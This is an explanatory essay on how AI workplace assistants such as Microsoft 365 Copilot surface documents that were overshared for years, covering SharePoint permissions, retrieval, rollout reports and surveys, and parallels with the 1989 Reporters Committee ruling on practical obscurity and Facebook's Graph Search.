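# How AI search at work exposes documents that were overshared for years

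## How a workplace assistant decides which documents to show

A workplace AI assistant answers employees' questions using their company's files, emails and chats. Microsoft sells one called Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that connect to the same sources. An employee preparing for a client call can ask where the account stands and get a few paragraphs drawn from last month's notes, a contract and an email thread, with links to each.

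Most of these products rely on inherited access, meaning that the assistant may read whatever its user may read. How safe this is depends on how carefully the company granted access, and many employees can open far more than anyone intended. This is usually called oversharing, which here means giving people permission to open material that they do not need and that its owner would not want them to read. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) defines it more broadly, as employees having more access than their roles require. That definition would include an accountant who can open the marketing team's font guide, so it seems better to keep the owner's wishes in the definition.

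For years, people rarely opened overshared files. Opening a file takes permission, but a person also has to suspect that it exists and then find it, which takes time, skill and some luck. That effort is search friction, and an assistant removes most of it. Microsoft now calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. It is harder to say whether search friction was ever a real safeguard.

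### Permissions, groups and links

SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files, uses access control lists to determine who can use each file. Microsoft's guide to SharePoint permissions describes such a list as a set of entries, each pairing a "principal" (a person or a group) with a right such as reading or writing. An entry for a group gives that right to every member. Companies grant much of their access through groups. A new team site comes with an Owners group that has full control, a Members group that can edit, and a Visitors group that can only read.

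Files rarely have their own access control lists. By default, a file inherits its permissions from its folder, the folder from the document library, and the library from the site. Microsoft's guide gives the example of an employee who creates a folder, shares it, and then uploads 75,000 files to it. The library now has two access control lists, one at its top level and one on the folder, and the folder's list governs all 75,000 files. Employees don't have to set permissions for each file, but if someone shares a folder too widely, files added later are overshared too.

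When someone shares a single file, it stops inheriting permissions from its folder. The system copies the file's current permissions, adds the new person, and from then on ignores changes to the folder above, with one exception. According to Microsoft's support pages, removing a person or group from the folder also removes them from the files beneath it, even those that no longer inherit. Sharing a folder only adds rights. Someone who could already edit one file inside keeps that right when a colleague shares the whole folder as view-only, as Microsoft's *Sharing SharePoint folder items with unique permissions* explains. This is one small reason permissions tend to grow over time.

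Other settings open a site to the whole staff at once. A SharePoint site is either private or public, where "public" means that any employee can find and open what is on it. People usually choose the setting when they create the site, and they often choose public. Public access works through a built-in group called "everyone except external users", which automatically includes every account the company adds. According to Microsoft's list of default groups, members of this group can edit as well as read what is on a public team site of the common type. A new hire can therefore open and change the contents of all such sites on the first morning, even though nobody decided to give that person access.

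A SharePoint site labeled "private" can still be readable by the entire staff. When an owner switches a public site to private, SharePoint removes the group that includes all staff, but the owner of a private site can add that group by hand. Microsoft's *"Everyone except external users" group is removed* gives the steps for restoring it after the switch.

A SharePoint link for "people in your organization" gives an employee access to a file only once that employee has the link and clicks on it, which Microsoft calls redeeming it. Until then, the file stays out of that employee's search results and Copilot's answers. People commonly misread this kind of link, assuming that creating it opens the file to the whole company. Microsoft compares the link to a secret key that people can pass on and the owner can revoke. "Anyone" links, which work without a sign-in, follow the same rule. A link for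 specific people lets the file appear in those people's searches straight away.

When someone emails a company-wide link from Outlook or shares it in a Teams chat, the system automatically redeems it for up to 100 individual recipients. They can then find the file by searching, even if they never opened the message. This does not happen for links sent to groups or posted in Teams channels.

If a company of 5,000 people has a salary file with a company-wide link that only 40 of them have used, the file is not yet searchable for the other 4,960. Any of the 40 can still forward the link. Measuring oversharing by counting company-wide links therefore overstates how many people Copilot could show the files to today, but not how many could eventually get access. Administrators have been able to make these links expire since March 2026, but nothing changes by default, according to Microsoft's *Set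 expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*.

### One question, followed through

In a Microsoft demonstration video about oversharing, customers press Adele Vance, a fictional sales employee, about products that her company has not announced, even internally. She asks Copilot for the 2025 product plans.

Before she typed, Microsoft's software had already read the text of the company's SharePoint files and built an index, which it extends daily for new documents on shared sites. The lexical part of the index records which words occur where. For the semantic part, the software turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A heading such as "roadmap for next year's releases" may then get numbers close to those for the phrase "upcoming products", although the two share no words. In Microsoft's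 example, a user searches for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the semantic index also brings in related words like "elated" and "amazed". Administrators can keep a whole site out of the search index, but they cannot turn off only the semantic part.

Copilot next turns Adele's request into a search. Microsoft also lets outside developers query the index behind Copilot, and the documentation for that service shows more of the mechanics than the descriptions of Copilot do. The service gives most passages a relevance score, which is the cosine similarity between the query and the passage:

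similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the passage's vector. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1. Microsoft rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, returns at most 25 passages per request, and tunes the service for recall, to miss as little relevant material as possible.

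The software filters documents by permission before passing any to the model. It compares Adele's identity and group memberships with the access control lists and drops every document she isn't allowed to open. The order matters because a model cannot quote a document it never received. Glean's *Top AI assistants for document permissions management* argues that language models do not reliably separate permitted from forbidden text once they have received both, so asking the model to withhold the forbidden text is a poor control. Glean has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that filters early, but Microsoft's engineers give their customers much the same advice.

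What the filter checks is only the recorded permission. It has no data on whether the owner of a file would mind.

Copilot adds the surviving passages to the prompt with Adele's question, and the model writes its answer from both. Fetching relevant documents and then having a language model write from them is called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot consults the index again to process the draft, then returns the answer with citations that link to the files.

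In the video, Adele gets links to several clearly sensitive documents and can open them directly. A colleague on the planning team has the confidential plan open, which the planner had stored on a private site, and sees unfamiliar names appear at the top of the document. Copilot's answer also mentions a new project, code-named Thunderbolt, that Adele had not asked about. She accepts Copilot's suggested follow-up question about it and is soon reading the project's detailed specifications and pricing.

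Microsoft staged this example, so it doesn't show how often such exposure happens, but it is the company's own account of what its product does when permissions are wrong and every component works as designed. Microsoft stresses that ordinary search could have exposed the same files, which is correct as far as permissions go. But with the older search, Adele would have had to think of words that appeared in the document, pick it out of a list and read it, whereas here she only had to make a vague request, and the software suggested the next one.

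### Whose permissions the software uses

Microsoft states in its description of Copilot's architecture that the assistant's access is always limited to the signed-in user's permissions. Some other designs for document-reading assistants have worse failures.

One way to connect the assistant is through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, with the right to read everything. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security weaknesses in language-model software, describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but logs in with a privileged account that can see all users' files. The repository can't block requests for files the user shouldn't see, because every request comes from an account with full rights. This can expose files even if nobody overshared them. OWASP recommends running the tool as the actual user,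 with the fewest rights the job needs, and having the document system, not the model, control access. Excessive Agency was sixth in the 2025 list and rose to third in the next (OWASP, 2026).

A smaller version of the same fault can arise inside Microsoft's own products. Copilot Studio lets employees build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and connect the agents' tools with their own credentials. Colleagues who use an agent connected this way can then get information that only its maker is allowed to see. Microsoft warns of this but leaves the option on by default. Switching it off stops agents that run on a schedule at night from working, because no user is present to sign in.

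An account with broad access is sometimes necessary. Before Copilot can search Google Drive or a company wiki, an administrator has to let a connector read the whole source so that the software can index it. What employees can then see in the results depends on which of Microsoft's two settings the administrator chooses. One shows people only the items they could open in the original system. The other makes everything visible to all staff, and an administrator who chooses it by accident has to delete the connection and build it again, because the setting cannot be changed afterwards.

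Some systems keep their own copy of the text and its permissions instead of querying SharePoint each time someone asks a question. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes one that its engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive files. The program stores the permitted users and groups with each passage and filters by those lists at query time. If someone loses access in SharePoint, they may still see the content until the program next copies the permissions. The customer knew this and accepted a limited delay.

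The delay varies. Permissions for most of Copilot's own connectors to outside systems used to update only in a full pass, which ran once a day by default, according to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). More frequent updates are now available. Azure AI Search, which Microsoft sells to developers who want their own index, misses some permission changes. Its SharePoint indexer, still in preview, detects a change to a single file that has its own permissions, but not a change to a site, library or folder from which files inherit theirs. SharePoint files normally inherit their permissions, so the indexer misses the most common way of restricting a set of documents. Microsoft tells administrators to trigger a refresh themselves after such a change.

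Other companies say their assistants also inherit the user's access. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* tells customers that ChatGPT can reach only what each user may already view, and Google says that Gemini has the same access to Workspace data as the person using it. Microsoft tested this on 18 May 2026 by giving ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise a link to a SharePoint file and asking each for a summary. Each assistant could read the file when the user had access to it, but not otherwise.

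Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, which reports these results, is meant to steer customers away from the three rivals, so its finding that they respect basic permissions deserves some trust because it runs against that purpose. Its complaints need more caution, but two fit the mechanics above. ChatGPT and Gemini can work from synced copies, which reflect permissions as of the last sync. When an administrator had restricted a site to groups that did not include the user, Claude still reported that the file existed and gave a rough summary from search metadata. The test covered one known file at a time, so it provides little evidence of what the assistants would return for an open question.

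### A rough count of readers

A simple model shows why the same permissions can be nearly harmless one year and a serious problem the next. For an overshared file,

expected readers = N × a × f

where N is the number of people with access, a is the share of them who go looking for something of that kind, and f is the chance that a look succeeds. The numbers in the table are invented. Picture a file of planned redundancies on a site that a manager once set to public.

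| Situation | N | a | f | Expected readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| With the assistant | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 300 |
| With the assistant, access cut to 20 people | 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

The number of readers grows 120-fold between the first row and the second, although nobody changes a permission. Easier searching accounts for a factor of 12. The other factor of 10 comes from a less certain assumption, that more people will look when looking takes only one typed sentence. If still only one person in a hundred looked, the assistant would produce 30 readers instead of 300. To get back to the original 2.5 readers with the assistant running, the company would have to limit access to about 42 people. Unlike the readers in the other rows, the 1.2 readers in the last row are all people who are supposed to read the file, if the company chose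 the 20 people with access well.

In the first row, the difficulty of searching keeps the expected number of readers down to 2.5, but if employees act independently, there is still about a 92 percent chance that at least one of them finds the file.

The designs described earlier mostly change N. For a public site, N is the whole staff, while for a company-wide link it is the people who have redeemed the link. With an unfiltered service account, N is everyone who can use the assistant, regardless of permissions. A stale index adds back people whom the owner has already removed.

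The formula still leaves out people who were not looking for the file, such as Adele, who did not know that Project Thunderbolt existed. A second term, N × u × m, counts them. Here u is the share of people with access who ask an ordinary question on a related subject, and m is the chance that the answer they read draws on the file. With invented numbers again, if 30 percent of the 5,000 ask the assistant about next year's budget or staffing, and 2 percent of the answers draw on the redundancy file, that adds 30 readers. If only 20 people had access, the second term would be 0.12.

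Accidents of this kind also happened with ordinary search, but the employee saw a title in a list of results and had to decide to open the document. An assistant can put the document's contents directly in its answer. A company that warns its staff against snooping, or tells them that it logs their searches, may well lower a, but this doesn't affect u, because an employee who asks about next year's budget is doing their job.

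## What happened when companies switched on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023 and released it to large companies late that year. Few had put their files in order first. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026), a guide for administrators, describes old files that had piled up for years, dead sites nobody had deleted, and content protected more by being hard to find than by planned security.

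Some administrators hoped that the software would make up for this. In February 2024, Chris_Ferraro asked on Microsoft's customer forum for a list of topics that Copilot refuses to discuss, such as salaries or disciplinary records (*Generally Sensitive Topics for Copilot*, 2024). Another member replied that Copilot has the same permissions as its user, so it gives no salary details to people who can't open them. That was correct, but it didn't answer Ferraro's question, which was whether Copilot treats pay as sensitive in itself. Permission filtering does not consider the subject of a document. Ferraro wrote back that Copilot was finding salary information for users with access to it. Those users may have been payroll staff doing their jobs, or employees who should never have had access.

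### The reports of 2024

By August 2024 some large companies had paused their rollouts. *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns* (Willison, 2024) comments on a news report that quoted Jack Berkowitz of Securiti, which sells data-governance software. Berkowitz said that in bigger companies with complicated SharePoint permissions, Copilot was summarizing information that people could technically open but shouldn't have been able to. A company that had set everything up cleanly from the start might avoid this, but Berkowitz said none had.

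Berkowitz did not name the companies in that quotation, and every company with this problem is a possible customer for Securiti. A paused rollout is stronger evidence that a company was worried than that its documents were exposed, because it may have paused after reading a warning. Willison added that nothing had malfunctioned, and that companies had raised similar concerns more than twenty years earlier about an internal search product, the Google Search Appliance.

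*Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024), a Slashdot post, quotes a November 2024 Business Insider report that some customers switched on Copilot and discovered that employees could read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR files. A Microsoft employee who knew about the complaints said, "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails." According to the report, some IT departments had opened their HR software to everyone by choosing "allow all", because selecting individual users was more work. This had caused little trouble while the average employee had no tool for finding the documents.

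The employee had inside knowledge and was speaking against Microsoft's interest, so the basic claim is more credible than a vendor's. But the account is second-hand, and it names neither the employee nor the customers. The employee also said that Joe Blow could "see everything", which is an exaggeration if Copilot shows people only what they have permission to open.

The HR documents are easier to explain than the emails. The documents may have been on a public SharePoint site, but normally only the owner can read a mailbox. For Joe Blow to see the CEO's emails, someone must have shared the mailbox too widely or saved messages in an open folder. Both mistakes are probably rarer than a public site.

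Another Business Insider article from late 2024 quoted a Microsoft employee who said that Copilot was very good at sharing information that customers did not want to share, such as salaries. Employees said that fixing this could take years. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft flying a sinking ship with Copilot and 'gimmicky' AI tools?* repeated these remarks and added that Copilot can bypass security measures, which the quoted employee had not said. This added claim suggests that Microsoft could solve the problem by fixing a bug, but customers had left the files open.

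Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, helped spread the story about HR documents. A month earlier, he had called Copilot disappointing and said that it didn't work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff blasts rival Microsoft’s ‘disappointing’ Copilot*. Salesforce competes with Microsoft, so his endorsement of the story adds nothing to the evidence. Microsoft's release of new tools and a deployment guide about oversharing is better evidence, because the company probably wouldn't have produced them for a few careless customers.

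### What public bodies found

Governments and universities have tested Copilot too, and they publish more about their own mistakes than companies do.

The Australian government trialed Microsoft 365 Copilot across its public service from January to June 2024. The trial covered 56 agencies and 5,765 licenses, according to The Decoder, and 2,000 people took part in the evaluation, which used surveys and interviews. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) blamed poor data management and permissions for inappropriate access to and sharing of sensitive information, according to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*. Participants described cases in which Copilot surfaced sensitive data that staff had not classified or stored properly. One interviewee said that an organization's SharePoint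 was in poor order and that users had found information they shouldn't have had access to, but called this a governance problem, "not a Copilot issue".

The interviewee's account is the best evidence of real exposure from the early rollouts. The agency that published the evaluation was not selling a fix, and the interviewee blamed the organization's own management of its files. Writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, Puthucode called the evaluation independent and welcomed its findings on productivity. But the interviewee's account is anonymous and leaves out which files the users found and how many people read them.

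The Australian evaluators also heard a concern about sensitivity labels, which are marks such as "confidential" that software can use to restrict a file. Some agencies apply them with a product called Janusseal, which did not work with Copilot. Interviewees thought that staff might therefore see material they had no permission to see. Microsoft replied that this was a labeling issue, not a security issue, and that Copilot had a built-in safeguard against it. The concern was about what could happen, whereas the interviewee's account described what users had already found.

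The government trials also suggest that Copilot makes documents easier to find. Australian participants said they spent less time as a "corporate archaeologist" digging for them. In a separate trial at the Australian Treasury, finding files on SharePoint was among the tasks Copilot did best, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, over 70 percent of users agreed that Copilot reduced the time they spent searching for information and doing mundane tasks. These are users' own impressions, and the British question combined searching with other chores. Easier searching also exposes overshared files, because Copilot finds a file equally fast whether or not its owner wanted the user to see it.

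The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested Copilot in spring 2024, in a program that Norway's data protection authority runs for new technology. Only a limited group of the university's more than 70,000 users took part. In *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024) stress that their report is not a scientific study, and they wrote it partly with Copilot's help. The report includes criticisms, even though Microsoft cooperated with the project and supported the work of the supplier, Crayon.

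Skipenes and colleagues describe Copilot as a clone of its user, with the same access. They explain that personal data comes within its reach at a large institution when staff keep working copies of documents outside the specialized systems meant for them, fail to classify them, or share them on collaboration sites. Copilot can then use those documents in a setting or for a purpose that the staff didn't intend. At a university, most of the people whose data is involved are students and research participants, who have much less power than the institution and don't know where the copies are.

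Cleaning up is hard at an organization like NTNU. Its team found that keeping up with Microsoft's announcements of changes could mean reading dozens of pages a week. Microsoft turns many new features on by default, so administrators have to spot the ones they don't want and turn them off. The team also rejected any plan that depends on changing how 70,000 users behave, calling it utopian. The report describes how exposures happen but does not estimate how many NTNU had.

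### How many companies held back

Many companies were still moving slowly in 2025. That January, the research firm Gartner reported that 47 percent of IT leaders had little or no confidence in their ability to manage Copilot's security and access risks, according to Lighthouse, which sells information governance services. Gartner's *Security and Governance* (Ryan and Roth, 2025) found that nearly half of respondents intended to run pilots or small deployments that year.

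The most quoted figure comes from a more recent survey by CoreView (2026) of 279 IT, security and compliance leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, 86 percent of them in the United States. CoreView reported that 66 percent of organizations had "delayed or cancelled" a Copilot deployment because of concerns about the data it could surface through SharePoint. Only 27 percent had been comfortable enough to go ahead anyway.

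The "delayed or cancelled" category counts a company that postponed its launch for a month to check the HR site the same as one that gave up on the product. CoreView's public summary gives the results but not the question, so it is unclear whether respondents offered the reason themselves or agreed with one that CoreView suggested. Even if CoreView had drawn its sample at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 60 to 72 percent. CoreView also sells a product for finding and repairing SharePoint permissions, and promotes it in its press release, *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

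In the same survey, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI was already surfacing confidential information in their organizations. This figure measures concern, not actual exposures, and its meaning changed as others repeated it. CoreView presents it as a result for the whole sample, but *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) gives it as the share of delaying organizations that delayed for this reason.

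CoreView found that 73 percent of top executives and vice presidents reported a delay or cancellation, compared with 60 percent of managers. Mitchell (2026), in *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*, gives the first figure as 75 percent. CoreView's chief executive said senior leaders pause because they can see exactly what AI will surface. Another possible explanation is that managers sometimes don't hear about a decision to postpone.

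Among organizations that had not deployed Copilot, 48 percent were highly worried about anonymous SharePoint links, compared with 14 percent of those that had. CoreView attributes the hesitation to the backlog of old links. But anonymous links are a strange reason to fear Copilot in particular, because Copilot finds such a file only for employees who have used the link. The worried organizations probably distrust their own SharePoint in general, perhaps with good reason. Those that deployed Copilot may also have been less worried because they had already cleaned up their links.

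Meanwhile, Copilot's sales grew. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that people had paid for over 30 million Copilot licenses, which Redmond puts at about 6.75 percent of all Microsoft 365 users. Only some of the other 93 percent lack a license because of fears about oversharing. Skipenes and colleagues thought NTNU would struggle to afford licenses for everyone, and many Australian public servants stopped using Copilot after a poor first experience or because checking its output took too long.

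### Whether Copilot adds a risk of its own

In December 2026 a TikTok sketch brought the dispute to a wider audience. Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm, posted the sketch, in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot draws on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and tells her that her role ends in February. Neither Brenda nor the leak is real, as John (2026) explains in the *Fortune* article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. Other vivid examples in this debate are also invented. CoreView asks its readers to imagine a worried employee who gets the layoff list from Copilot, and Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes a finance analyst who comes across a spreadsheet of bonuses.

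Microsoft responds to such stories by saying that Copilot shows users only the company data they already have permission to view. If Brenda can read the restructuring plan through Copilot, she could have opened it before Copilot arrived, and so could everyone else with the same permission.

This defense is more than blame-shifting, because an overshared file is open to any resentful employee willing to spend a weekend searching, and to any outsider who steals an employee's password. In the invented example, someone would probably have found the redundancy file by ordinary search. Making search worse would lower that chance but leave the file open. A Slashdot commenter compared this to taking down the sign that advertises free water at a public fountain but leaving the fountain to dispense poison.

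Microsoft also can't easily tell which open files are mistakes, because a staff handbook and a list of planned redundancies on the same public site have the same permissions. The governance failures also predate Copilot. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance specialists, notes that people in the field had been calling for well-managed SharePoint permissions for many years. The Australian interviewee, who worked with the product, came to the same conclusion as Microsoft.

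Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, told *Fortune* that companies' permission systems were built for humans, on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Agents don't get frustrated or tired, so friction doesn't deter them, and they find and exploit overly broad access much as they find flaws in software. On this view, the safeguard was a combination of permissions and the difficulty of using them, and AI has removed the difficulty.

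Microsoft and Bargury can both be right, because they are describing different parts of the model of expected readers. Microsoft is talking about how many people can open a file, which Copilot doesn't change, while Bargury is talking about how many of them go looking and how often they succeed. A company needs all three numbers to estimate how many employees will read the redundancy file next month, and "no new access" means only that the first number hasn't changed.

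Bargury's history is less convincing than the point about agents. The claim that permission systems were designed around friction would need evidence that their designers intended it. Redmond's description of the years before Copilot suggests that permissions grew unmanaged and obscurity happened to limit the damage. Microsoft had also been selling search for years, which would be odd if it relied on files being hard to find. Friction seems to have protected documents by accident. Removing it still does harm, but nobody was responsible for maintaining it or had to decide whether to give it up.

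Microsoft (2026) concedes part of this in a guide to how it manages Copilot internally, telling customers that because Copilot goes through a company's data so quickly, "the old method of security through obscurity doesn't cut it." Petri likewise blames permissions, then warns that Copilot removes the protection of companies that still rely on nobody visiting their old sites.

Skipenes and colleagues raise a concern that better permissions would not resolve. Throughout the project, people told them that Copilot brings no new risk because it uses only information the user can already reach. The team answers with the example of an employee who wants to know what mood a colleague is in. In theory, the employee could read every email and chat message the two have exchanged and form an opinion, but that might take many hours, while Copilot can do it in seconds. The team expects people to use Copilot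 this way simply because they can, and a manager could judge a subordinate's performance the same way without the subordinate finding out.

In this example, nobody has overshared anything. The employee received each message properly and needs to keep access to it, so the request would still work even if the company corrected every permission. The answer may also be wrong, since the team saw that Copilot tended to agree with leading questions, such as whether a named colleague looks a bit grumpy today.

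NTNU's rules on job applications raise a similar difficulty. If someone applies for two posts, the university must treat the applications as separate cases, and an assessment made in one must not influence the other. An official who works on both has good reason to open both files, but asking Copilot about the applicant could combine the two assessments in one paragraph. Microsoft's defense works well for the salary file on a public site, where the permission itself is the mistake, but not for the grumpy colleague or the job applicant. In those cases, people are entitled to read the documents, and Copilot has made the documents easier to combine.

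### Why so few companies report an incident

Bargury told *Fortune* that Zenity had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells software for policing AI agents inside companies and raised $125 million in August 2026, so it has a clear interest in the claim. It can also see into customers' systems, which outsiders cannot. But Bargury named no company and did not mention layoffs. The statement also covers more than oversharing, since its wording would include agents that run with their makers' credentials.

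Other firms that sell help tell similar stories. *Data Privacy*, from BDO, a consultancy that advises companies on Copilot, mentions organizations that launched it with a small group and only then realized they had a problem with unchecked access. The people who have seen the most cases also profit from alarm, and outsiders can't check their accounts because consultants usually can't name their clients.

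Companies have little reason to disclose what Copilot exposed. A company that announced its salary files had been open to all staff would embarrass itself, and employees might look for other exposed files before it could restrict them. It may also be unclear whether there is anything to report, since nobody broke in and everyone who read the files had permission in the system. Any investigation would examine permissions the company set itself, so it has less reason to want an explanation than the victim of an outside attack.

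The company often won't know that an employee has read an overshared file, because opening it with valid permission looks like ordinary work in the log and the employee has good reasons to keep quiet. Another Slashdot commenter made this point about the years before Copilot, when open files had supposedly caused no trouble. Someone who had read the chief executive's emails was unlikely to mention it, so the lack of complaints didn't show that nobody was reading them.

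The shortage of named cases is therefore weak evidence that exposures are rare, because there would be few named cases even if exposures were common. It isn't evidence that they are common either. The Australian trial supports the claim that Copilot has led real employees to files they should not have been able to open, and Business Insider's source supports it less firmly. Neither shows how often this happens. To estimate that, a company would have to compare its permission records, which show what employees can open, with its logs, which show what they read through Copilot.

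## Criminal records in 1989 and Facebook search in 2013

Microsoft defends Copilot by saying that it shows people only what they could already open. Facebook made almost the same defense in 2013 when it launched a new search tool. In the 1980s, American journalists argued in court that arrest records open at local courthouses did not become private just because the FBI had gathered them into one file. Many reporters accepted Facebook's defense, but the Supreme Court rejected the journalists' argument. Both disputes were about whether people can become more exposed when the rules on who may see their information stay the same.

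### The FBI's file on Charles Medico

A "rap sheet" is the FBI's summary of one person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. In 1989 the bureau had rap sheets on more than 24 million people. It built them from entries that local, state and federal agencies sent in voluntarily.

In 1978 Robert Schakne, a CBS reporter, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers, William, Phillip, Samuel and Charles Medico. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three brothers only after they had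 died. Charles was still alive when the case reached the Supreme Court.

The Department of Justice had said that it had no record of financial crimes by Charles Medico, but it refused to say whether it had a record of other crimes. By then the journalists wanted only information that was already on the public record somewhere. An appeals court sided with them, holding that a person's privacy interest in such information was minimal at best.

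The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Justice John Paul Stevens acknowledged in the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that arrests and convictions are public events which courts usually document. But he saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. He adopted the government's term "practical obscurity" for the protection information has when it is open in principle but hard to find or assemble.

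Stevens pointed out that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events in them were public. Congress had let only certain groups, such as banks and the nuclear industry, see rap sheets, and it had passed the Privacy Act of 1974 largely out of concern about computer data banks. He also argued that if the summaries were freely available, nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to get them. This argument is weaker than the others because it would apply to almost any document requested under the act.

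Stevens also found that disclosure would do little for the public interest the act was meant to serve, which is showing what the government is doing. Medico's arrests, if there were any, would reveal nothing directly about the congressman's behavior or the Defense Department's contracts. Because an agency may not consider who is asking, it would have to give a landlord or an employer whatever it gave a reporter.

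The court therefore set a rule for all third-party requests for law enforcement records about private citizens. Such a request can reasonably be expected to invade the citizen's privacy, and the invasion is unwarranted if the government merely happens to hold the records. All nine justices agreed that Medico's file should stay closed, but Harry Blackmun and William Brennan rejected the blanket rule. Blackmun gave the example of a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet shows a conviction for tax fraud five years earlier.

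The case is an inexact precedent for Copilot because the FBI's compiled file had never been public. The court kept the file closed and left the courthouse records as accessible as before. An investigator with enough time could still have visited the courthouses and summarized Medico's record. The ruling supports the idea that a collection of open records can expose a person more than the separate records do, but it does not stop people from collecting records they are allowed to read.

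### The objection from the press

Twenty years later, The News Media & The Law's *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009) described how the decision had affected public records. The magazine belongs to the Reporters Committee, which lost the case, so it is hardly neutral, but it gives specific examples. It argues that arrests do show what the government is doing. For example, arrests that never lead to prosecution show how officials decide which cases to drop.

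The magazine also notes that someone who requests a record naming a living person has to show that it would reveal something about the government's conduct, which is hard to do without having the record. In another case, a man asked for documents that he had obtained years earlier through the same act. An appeals court refused, reasoning that the documents were presumably no longer freely available, since he was using the act to get them. The court was using the weak argument from the Medico case to close records that the government had already released.

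This spread was partly official policy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told federal agencies to apply the "practical obscurity" standard to every question of public availability under the act.

*The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) quotes a more basic objection from Jane Kirtley, a scholar of media law. She argued that Stevens had confused an expectation of privacy with an expectation of not being discovered. Paper in a file drawer takes longer to retrieve than a database entry, she wrote, but moving data from one form to the other should not change its public nature. Microsoft argues similarly that Copilot makes files easier to find without changing who has permission to see them.

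Kirtley is right that a record's legal status doesn't depend on how long it takes to find. Making records hard to find is also a crude way to protect people, since it hides a corrupt official's record along with a private citizen's, and anyone who can pay an investigator can get around it. But she assumes that people have reason to care only about legal status. Someone whose old arrest was on paper in one county and now appears in any employer's search has lost something, even if the record's legal status hasn't changed. In 2004, Utah's Judicial Council weighed both points. It said practical obscurity had helped balance access and privacy, conceded that the idea might turn out to be "a quaint, Luddite notion", and recommended putting court records online.

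### Facebook's Graph Search

*Introducing Graph Search Beta* (Stocky and Rasmussen, 2013) announced a tool in January 2013 that let Facebook's users search for people, photos, places and interests by combining conditions, such as "people who like tennis and live nearby" or "friends of friends who have been to Yosemite National Park". Until then, users could not even search for friends who lived in a certain town or liked a particular film (*Facebook unveils social 'graph' search feature*, MPR News, 2013).

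The information was already on Facebook before Graph Search, spread over individual profiles. Suppose a user had 300 friends and each of them had 100 other friends. Finding the friends of friends who had been to Yosemite would have meant opening as many as 30,000 profiles. At 20 seconds each, that would have taken about 167 hours, which Graph Search replaced with one typed phrase.

Facebook changed nobody's privacy settings. Stocky and Rasmussen wrote that Graph Search followed the audience setting of each piece of content and that people could see only what they could already view elsewhere on the site. This makes Graph Search a closer precedent for Copilot than the Medico case. The software assembled a new list each time a user asked for one, rather than opening a closed file.

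Two days after the announcement, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, argued in *Obscurity* (2013) that the debate about Facebook's privacy settings missed the point. They accepted that Facebook appeared to respect the settings, but argued that users stood to lose obscurity, the degree of safety that information has because it is hard to find or understand. They wrote that a determined searcher with the right tools can always find the information, but the effort deters people who care less.

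They also disliked the popular complaint that the tool would help stalkers, because it suggested that only people with bad intentions cause harm, when a well-meant search can cause harm too. They imagined a later version that searched the posts people had liked or commented on. Someone who never wrote about politics, but sometimes liked a friend's political post, might then appear in a list of left-wing friends. The list would reveal a view the person had kept quiet about, or it might be wrong, since people also click "like" out of friendship.

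Hartzog and Selinger asked how users could foresee all the queries that might expose them. Facebook's settings worked item by item, so a person could check who would see their photo or hometown, but not which results they would appear in when a search combined the two. Similarly, the owner of a document can check who may open it, but not which questions an AI assistant will use it to answer.

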